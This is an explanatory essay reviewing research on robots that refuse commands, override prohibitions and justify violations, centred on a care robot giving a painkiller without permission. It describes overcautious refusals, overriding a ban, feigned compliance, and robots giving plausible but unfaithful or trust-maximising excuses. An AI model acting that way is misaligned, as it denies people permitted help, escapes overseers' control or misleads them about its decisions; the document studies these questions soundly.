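Survey respondents disagreed about who should object. Some thought everyone on a team shares the responsibility, while others thought it belongs only to leaders. One man considered it everyone's duty but didn't want robots to do it, because he thought people who buy a robot want it to do its tasks, not challenge their beliefs. The survey can't show how common each view is, and it concerned remarks between colleagues rather than commands. But it suggests that an objection, however it is worded, will annoy people who think robots shouldn't object.

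### When refusing does harm

The case for refusal is strongest when a command would wrong somebody other than the speaker, because a robot that always obeys will carry out harmful commands from anyone with access to it. Some evidence also suggests that people heed a robot's objections. In experiments that Briggs and colleagues summarise, participants told a robot to knock down towers of soda cans, and it protested when they came to the red one. The robot would have complied after three repeated requests, but between a third and a half of the participants ended the task before that point.

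These experiments also show why mistaken refusals matter. A hidden operator controlled the robot, and its protests could stop people even though only a tower of cans was at stake. A protest based on a faulty sensor or a badly written rule could stop them too. A rule like Briggs and Scheutz's, which allows refusal whenever harm is possible, would be especially prone to mistaken refusals in a home. Under such a rule, a robot could refuse to help a frail patient walk to the window because the patient might fall, even if the patient understands and accepts the risk. Unlike a healthy person, a patient who depends on the robot can't ignore it and go anyway. When only the person giving the instruction is at risk, the robot should probably state the risk and then accept the person's decision.

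Many people's first concern about robots that refuse orders is losing control. New America's *When should a robot say no to its human owner?* records that a British tabloid called the Tufts research "terrifying". IEEE Spectrum counters that it is unrealistic to expect robots to obey everyone they meet. Refusing is also a much smaller step than overriding a prohibition, because the robot only declines to take part and people can still do the task themselves. The exception is an order to stop, since a robot that refuses it keeps acting against a person's will. Designers should exempt that order from the five conditions and ensure the robot always has a safe way to obey it.

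A robot could avoid confrontation by pretending to accept a command and never carrying it out. Briggs and colleagues advise against this because it may deceive people, and because anyone listening would conclude that the robot approves of the command. The person who gave the command would also lose the chance to correct the robot if it had misunderstood.

A robot that objects to what people do, and not only to what they ask of it, also risks becoming a surveillance machine, which Wen and Williams warn against. To object to a sexist remark between colleagues, it has to listen to all their conversations, whereas explaining why it won't carry out a command only requires it to attend to what people say to it. Without prompting, about 20 of the 200 participants in the study by Mott and colleagues asked what data the robot collects, and some asked whether it would report them to a supervisor. About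 15 asked about the values and biases of the people who made it.

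## Justifying a violation to the people affected

If the bedside robot overrides the ban and gives the painkiller, it has to explain an action it can't undo, unlike a robot that explains why it is refusing an instruction. Once the connection returns, the supervisor will want to know why the patient received a drug without permission. If the robot withholds the drug instead, the patient can fairly ask why it let the pain continue.

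### Which facts change the blame

Malle (2021), in *Moral Judgments*, reviews research on how people work out how much blame somebody deserves. His account goes back to *A Theory of Blame* (2014), which he wrote with Steve Guglielmo and Andrew Monroe. The seriousness of the broken norm sets an initial level of blame. People then usually look for further facts in this order:

1. **Causation.** Did the agent contribute to what happened?
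2. **Intention.** Did the agent want this outcome, and did it believe that its action would bring it about?
3. **Reasons**, if the violation was intentional. A reason that the community accepts lowers the blame, and a bad reason can raise it.
4. **Preventability**, if the violation was unintentional. Could the agent have foreseen the outcome and stopped it, and did it have a duty to do so?

Suppose the robot gives the drug and the patient has an allergic reaction. The severity of the pain is a good reason for breaking the permission rule. But the robot didn't intend the allergic reaction, so people will ask whether it could have foreseen it. If the allergy was in records the robot could read, it could have, and a carer has a duty to check. The severity of the pain does little to justify failing to do so.

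Better prediction helps a robot prevent some violations but makes the remaining ones harder to excuse. A robot that forecasts a high risk of somebody stepping on broken glass and carries on regardless can't claim that the injury was unforeseeable, although a simpler robot without that forecast could.

The psychologist Mark Alicke has a less flattering theory, that people react to the event first and then interpret causes and intentions to fit that reaction. Malle considers the evidence for this mostly indirect, but he accepts that people have a lot of leeway in imagining what somebody could have known. They probably have even more with a robot, since few people know what its sensors can detect. A record of what the robot detected would reduce the guesswork.

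*Who is responsible?* (2025), which discusses blame for robot errors, describes another bias. People tend to credit many people for good events but hold only a few responsible for bad ones. If the robot is the obvious culprit, they may overlook whoever failed to repair the connection or provide a second way to reach the supervisor. The robot's account should include those failures, although they don't justify its own choice.

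### From a stored trace to an answer

Langley (2019), in *Explainable, Normative, and Justified Agency*, uses the term "justified agency" for a system that follows society's norms and explains its activities in terms of those norms. His example is a driver who runs red lights to get a friend with a ruptured appendix to hospital, and later explains that saving a life mattered more than the traffic laws. To give such an explanation, a machine has to evaluate alternatives when it decides, store them with its reasons, retrieve the ones relevant to a question, and express them without needless detail.

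The execution trace that Scheutz and colleagues proposed stores a record of what the robot did. *Generating Justifications for Norm-Related Agent Decisions* (Kasenberg, Roque et al., 2019) addresses how a robot can answer when people ask it to justify its actions. In the paper's example, a simulated robot goes to a shop that sells a pair of glasses and a watch. The robot's owner wants both, but the robot can afford only one. It has a norm to leave with as many of the items as possible and a norm never to leave with anything it hasn't bought. The second norm has a higher priority, so no number of extra items could justify a theft. The robot buys only the glasses and leaves.

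Kasenberg, Thielstrom and Scheutz (2020), in *Generating Explanations for Temporal Logic Planner Decisions*, set out the full procedure for answering "Why $\psi$?", where $\psi$ is any statement in temporal logic about what the robot did:

1. The program checks whether $\psi$ is true. If someone asks why the robot didn't buy anything, it replies that it bought the glasses.
2. If $\psi$ is true, the program looks for any possible course of events in which it would have been false. If there is none, the robot says so. It couldn't have bought everything, for example.
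3. Otherwise, the program temporarily makes "not $\psi$" the most important norm and plans again. This produces the best alternative in which $\psi$ is false. The program then compares the norms broken in that alternative with those the robot actually broke.

Suppose someone asks why the robot didn't leave with both items. The best way to do that would have been to pick up both, pay for one and walk out. That would have broken the norm against theft, while the robot's actual behaviour only failed to bring everything home. The robot answers that the alternative would have broken more important rules, and gives the details if asked. The program also finds the smallest set of facts that proves a violation. For the theft, those facts are that the robot has left the shop, is holding the item and hasn't bought it, all at the same moment.

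When someone asks why it bought the glasses, the robot says that it could have avoided buying them without breaking more important rules, since buying the watch would have been just as good. This means it had no particular reason to choose the glasses.

The program plans the alternative only after the question is asked, so the answer depends on the norms the robot has at that point. In *Engaging in Dialogue about an Agent's Norms and Behaviors* (Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues, 2019), users can add norms by speaking to the robot. In one example, a user tells the robot after the shopping trip that it must not leave the store. When asked which rules it broke, the robot then lists this one, although it did not have the rule when it left. This could easily mislead a supervisor investigating an incident, so the trace should contain the norms and priorities that applied at each decision.

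To test the answers, the researchers showed 89 people five written dialogues each. One group read the system's own answers. Another read the same content with the logical formulas translated almost word for word, and a third read short statements such as "The alternative would have broken more important rules." People who read the system's answers found them easier to understand than the other groups found theirs, and felt that they better understood how the robot made decisions. They also trusted the robot more than the group that read the literal translations did, but the difference from the group that read short statements narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06), so it isn't clear that naming the rules made people trust the robot more. According to the 2020 paper, the experiment doesn't show the value of the underlying explanation algorithm.

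### A constructed exchange at the bedside

The invented exchange below applies the same approach to the bedside robot after it has given the drug. It assumes that the robot's norms rank relieving severe pain above getting permission.

| Supervisor's question | Robot's answer | Basis for the answer |
|---|---|---|
| What did you do? | I called you six times without an answer. At 9:40 I gave the patient one dose of the painkiller. | Recorded actions |
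| Which rule did you break? | I gave medication without your permission. | The action is still in the forbidden set |
| Why didn't you get permission? | I couldn't. The connection was down. | Failed calls in the trace |
| Why didn't you wait? | I would have left the patient in severe pain, which breaks a more important rule. | Comparison with the best alternative |
| How did you know the drug was safe? | The records listed no allergy and no other dose today. I didn't ask the patient about other doses. | Facts the robot used, and a check missing from the trace |
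| What if you had needed permission however bad the pain was? | I would have kept calling, and the patient would have stayed in pain. | A new plan with the changed norm |

The answer about safety is probably the most useful to the supervisor because it reveals a mistake. A robot that selected only the facts in its favour would have stopped after the first sentence of that answer. In the answer about waiting, the robot reports a ranking of norms but doesn't defend it. If the supervisor thinks that permission should come first, the people who chose the ranking have to justify it.

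Kasenberg and colleagues' system could not yet produce this whole exchange. It can say that something was impossible but not why, so the robot would need another way to link the failed calls to the broken connection. The method also requires every action to have one certain result that the robot knows. The bedside robot didn't know when the connection would return, so there is no single alternative to compare with what it did. It would have to say something like "I expected the pain to last at least another hour." Kasenberg and colleagues leave open how a robot should explain such decisions, especially when a sensible one turns out badly by chance.

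The patient and the supervisor need different answers. Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2021), in *Explaining in Time*, point out that someone in a hospital room can't wait for a full audit of the robot's reasoning. They recommend a short answer first, with more detail on request. Their system doesn't track what the listener already knows or why they are asking, so it would give a frightened patient and a supervisor the same reply.

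### How people judge a robot's choice

People may not apply the same standards to a robot as to a human carer. *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?* (Malle, Scheutz and colleagues, 2015) compared judgements of humans and robots in a dilemma where sacrificing one person would save several, using two online experiments with 316 people in total. Participants expected the sacrifice more strongly from a robot than from a human, and blamed a robot more than a human for not making it. They generally considered the sacrifice permissible for a human, but still blamed a human more for making it than for doing nothing.

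In *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, Malle and Scheutz found further evidence of this asymmetry in blame in three more studies. According to Malle's review, later experiments suggest that the asymmetry comes from which justifications people accept. People's blame depended on whether they saw a justification for the human's or the machine's choice, but their views on what each should do did not follow the same pattern. For example, people might understand why a human can't bring themselves to kill someone, but not accept the same justification from a robot.

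People do not always want robots to save as many lives as possible. *Innocence over utilitarianism* describes eight experiments with 3,752 people, in which doing nothing was not an option. Participants judged a robot more favourably for rescuing one innocent accident victim than for rescuing two people who had caused the accident.

The trolley-style results suggest that people may blame the bedside robot more for withholding the drug than they would blame a human carer. This is only a guess, because breaking a rule about permission is very different from sacrificing a life. Showing that an action was permissible doesn't help much either. In one trolley experiment that Malle reviews, 65 percent of people said that diverting the train was permissible, but 49 percent of another group said that it was morally wrong.

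IMPO's *When Expressive Humanoid Robots Are Awkward, People Become Wary, Study Says* includes a summary by researchers who studied people interacting with robots in person. They found that an error by a motionless robot looks mechanical, whereas people seem to take the same error by an expressive robot as a social violation. If so, giving a care robot a friendly face also increases its need to justify itself.

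### Whether a justification restores trust

Most research on regaining trust concerns robots that malfunction. Kox (2025) notes that much less is known about the harm done by a robot's deliberate choices. An override is such a choice, so an apology for a mistake doesn't really fit.

*The Power of Justifications to Repair Human-Robot Trust, Even Under Moral Disagreement* reports three experiments with 3,596 people, in which a robot facing two conflicting norms broke one of them and then accounted for its choice. An explanation gave the robot's reason for acting, while a justification also named the norm or value that the action upheld. For example, "I gave the drug because the patient asked for it" would be an explanation, and "I gave the drug because I must not leave a patient in severe pain" would be a justification. Justifications reduced disapproval and restored trust more than explanations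 did, even among people who thought the robot had made the wrong choice. The researchers conclude that people blame the robot for the particular violation but still think it can generally make trustworthy decisions.

Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Say No*, measured trust during an interaction. Their 38 participants played a firefighting computer game of about 20 minutes with a robot teammate. Halfway through, the robot didn't come when the player called it, because it was helping somebody leave the building. The player couldn't see this. Half of the players received the message "I'm busy", and the other half learned that the robot had to help someone evacuate first. After 30 seconds, the robot came back to help. Players rated their trust from 1 to 10 at several points:

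| Message | Before | Immediately after | End of game |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm busy" | 8.11 | 4.26 | 6.21 |
| Helping someone evacuate | 7.95 | 4.74 | 7.89 |

The justification didn't prevent the initial drop in trust, but trust then recovered almost completely. The difference at the end was statistically significant, although there were only 19 people in each group. On a longer questionnaire given before and after the game, trust fell by nearly the same amount in both groups, 6.35 points with the curt message and 5.79 with the justification. The justification was also longer and more polite, and the word "first" implied that the robot would come back, so the moral reason may not account for the whole effect.

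### When a good account hides a bad decision

People can reasonably trust someone whose decision they disagree with. A supervisor might think that a nurse should have waited and still respect the nurse's reasons. But the same tendency would let a robot keep people's trust after a bad decision by citing a respectable norm. Players in the firefighting game could not check the robot's message, so it would presumably have restored just as much trust if the robot had been standing idle in another room.

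Some evidence suggests that honesty can make trust harder to repair. Webb and colleagues cite an experiment by Bai and Chen in which a robot departed from a person's directions and then gave one of several explanations. Trust recovered most when the robot blamed external factors and least when it admitted a problem with its integrity. A robot trained to maximise trust could therefore learn to blame circumstances even when they were not the cause.

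In an experiment reported by Vonasch, a robot offered people a cookie and two dollars, explaining that it had already eaten cookies with friends. People found this implausible from a robot, trusted it less and were less likely to accept the offer. Papagni (2022), in *Challenges and solutions for trustworthy explainable robots*, argues that perfect explanations don't exist and that whether an explanation fosters trust depends on its plausibility. Judging explanations by their plausibility gives people little protection, because a false explanation can be plausible and a true one, such as "somebody entered the wrong weight for pain", may sound odd.

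An account is evidence of a good decision only if the robot would be less able to give it after a bad one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a supervisor expects 80 percent of overrides to be sound, and that the robot gives a convincing account of 90 percent of both sound and unsound ones. A convincing account should then leave the supervisor's estimate at 80 percent. If checks against the trace reduced the figure for unsound overrides to 30 percent, a convincing account would raise the estimate to

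$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.9}{0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.3} \approx 0.92$$

### What ties an account to the decision

Langley wants genuine insight into why a system acted, and rejects plausible stories that it constructs afterward. Arnold and colleagues agree, and call explanations that cite norms "crass and manipulative" to the extent that those norms don't guide the robot. They think a robot should mention a norm to describe its decision accurately, not to clear itself of blame.

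Their system connects the robot's answers to its decisions by using the same norms and priorities to plan and to answer. The robot chooses an action because no alternative satisfies its norms better, and its answer compares that action with the best alternative. The answer is therefore faithful to the decision, but it may still be false because the trace may contain an error, such as the tablet under the bed.

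One way to test a robot's explanation is to change the fact it cites and rerun the decision. The utilitarian version of the HERA robot would give the drug even for a slight ache. If it told the supervisor that it acted because the pain was severe, it would cite a true fact and a good reason, but the severity made no difference to its choice. Rerunning the decision with mild pain would reveal this. The test can go wrong when a robot has two reasons that are each sufficient, since removing either one leaves the decision unchanged even if both mattered.

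Language models make this problem harder. A model can turn a log into a fluent account of a decision it took no part in, and it has learned from human writing what a good excuse sounds like. If the log shows that the robot gave a painkiller while the patient was in pain, the model will very likely write that the robot wanted to relieve the pain, even if the actual cause was a script that gives the drug every morning. The risk is similar if a vision-language-action model moves the arm, because that model has no stored norm to cite in the account.

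Even when the same model plans and explains an action, its explanation may not match how it chose that action. This is a good reason to score only a planner's actions, as NormAct does. The text a model writes before acting may influence what it does, but that has to be tested, for example by altering the stated reason and checking whether the action changes.

A language model could be used more safely to phrase an answer that another program has already worked out. Kasenberg and colleagues' sentence templates cover only a small part of temporal logic and sound stilted, so a model could help a great deal. A checker would then have to compare each claim in the model's sentence with the trace and reject any that the trace doesn't support, such as "I was worried about you."

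People also need evidence they can check. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), a study of construction-style tasks, found that a robot's expressions after an error made people feel better about the interaction but only partly restored their belief in its reliability. It recommends adding evidence, such as a photograph of the workspace or a confidence score. The bedside robot could likewise provide the call log, the medication record and the readings it used to judge the pain.

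### Promises and changes to the norms

After a violation, people may also want to know that it won't happen again. A promise can help, but according to research summarised in *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026), a robot that promises to do better and then fails again loses more trust than one that says nothing. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) describes an experiment by Esterwood and Robert in which none of the strategies tested (apologies, denials, explanations and promises) fully restored trust after three violations. Webb and colleagues suggest that the violations may have come too close together for trust to recover. Still, a robot should probably promise only changes it has already made.

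Kasenberg and colleagues' dialogue system lets people make such a change. A user can say "suppose" followed by a different norm, ask what the robot would have done, and then say "make it so" to adopt the norm. The supervisor could use this to require the robot to ask about earlier doses before it gives a painkiller. But the system doesn't check who is speaking, and new norms take priority over old ones, so a patient who wanted more painkillers could remove the ban by telling the robot that it may give medication without permission. Kasenberg and colleagues suggest letting only trusted users remove norms, and perhaps making some moral norms impossible to remove.
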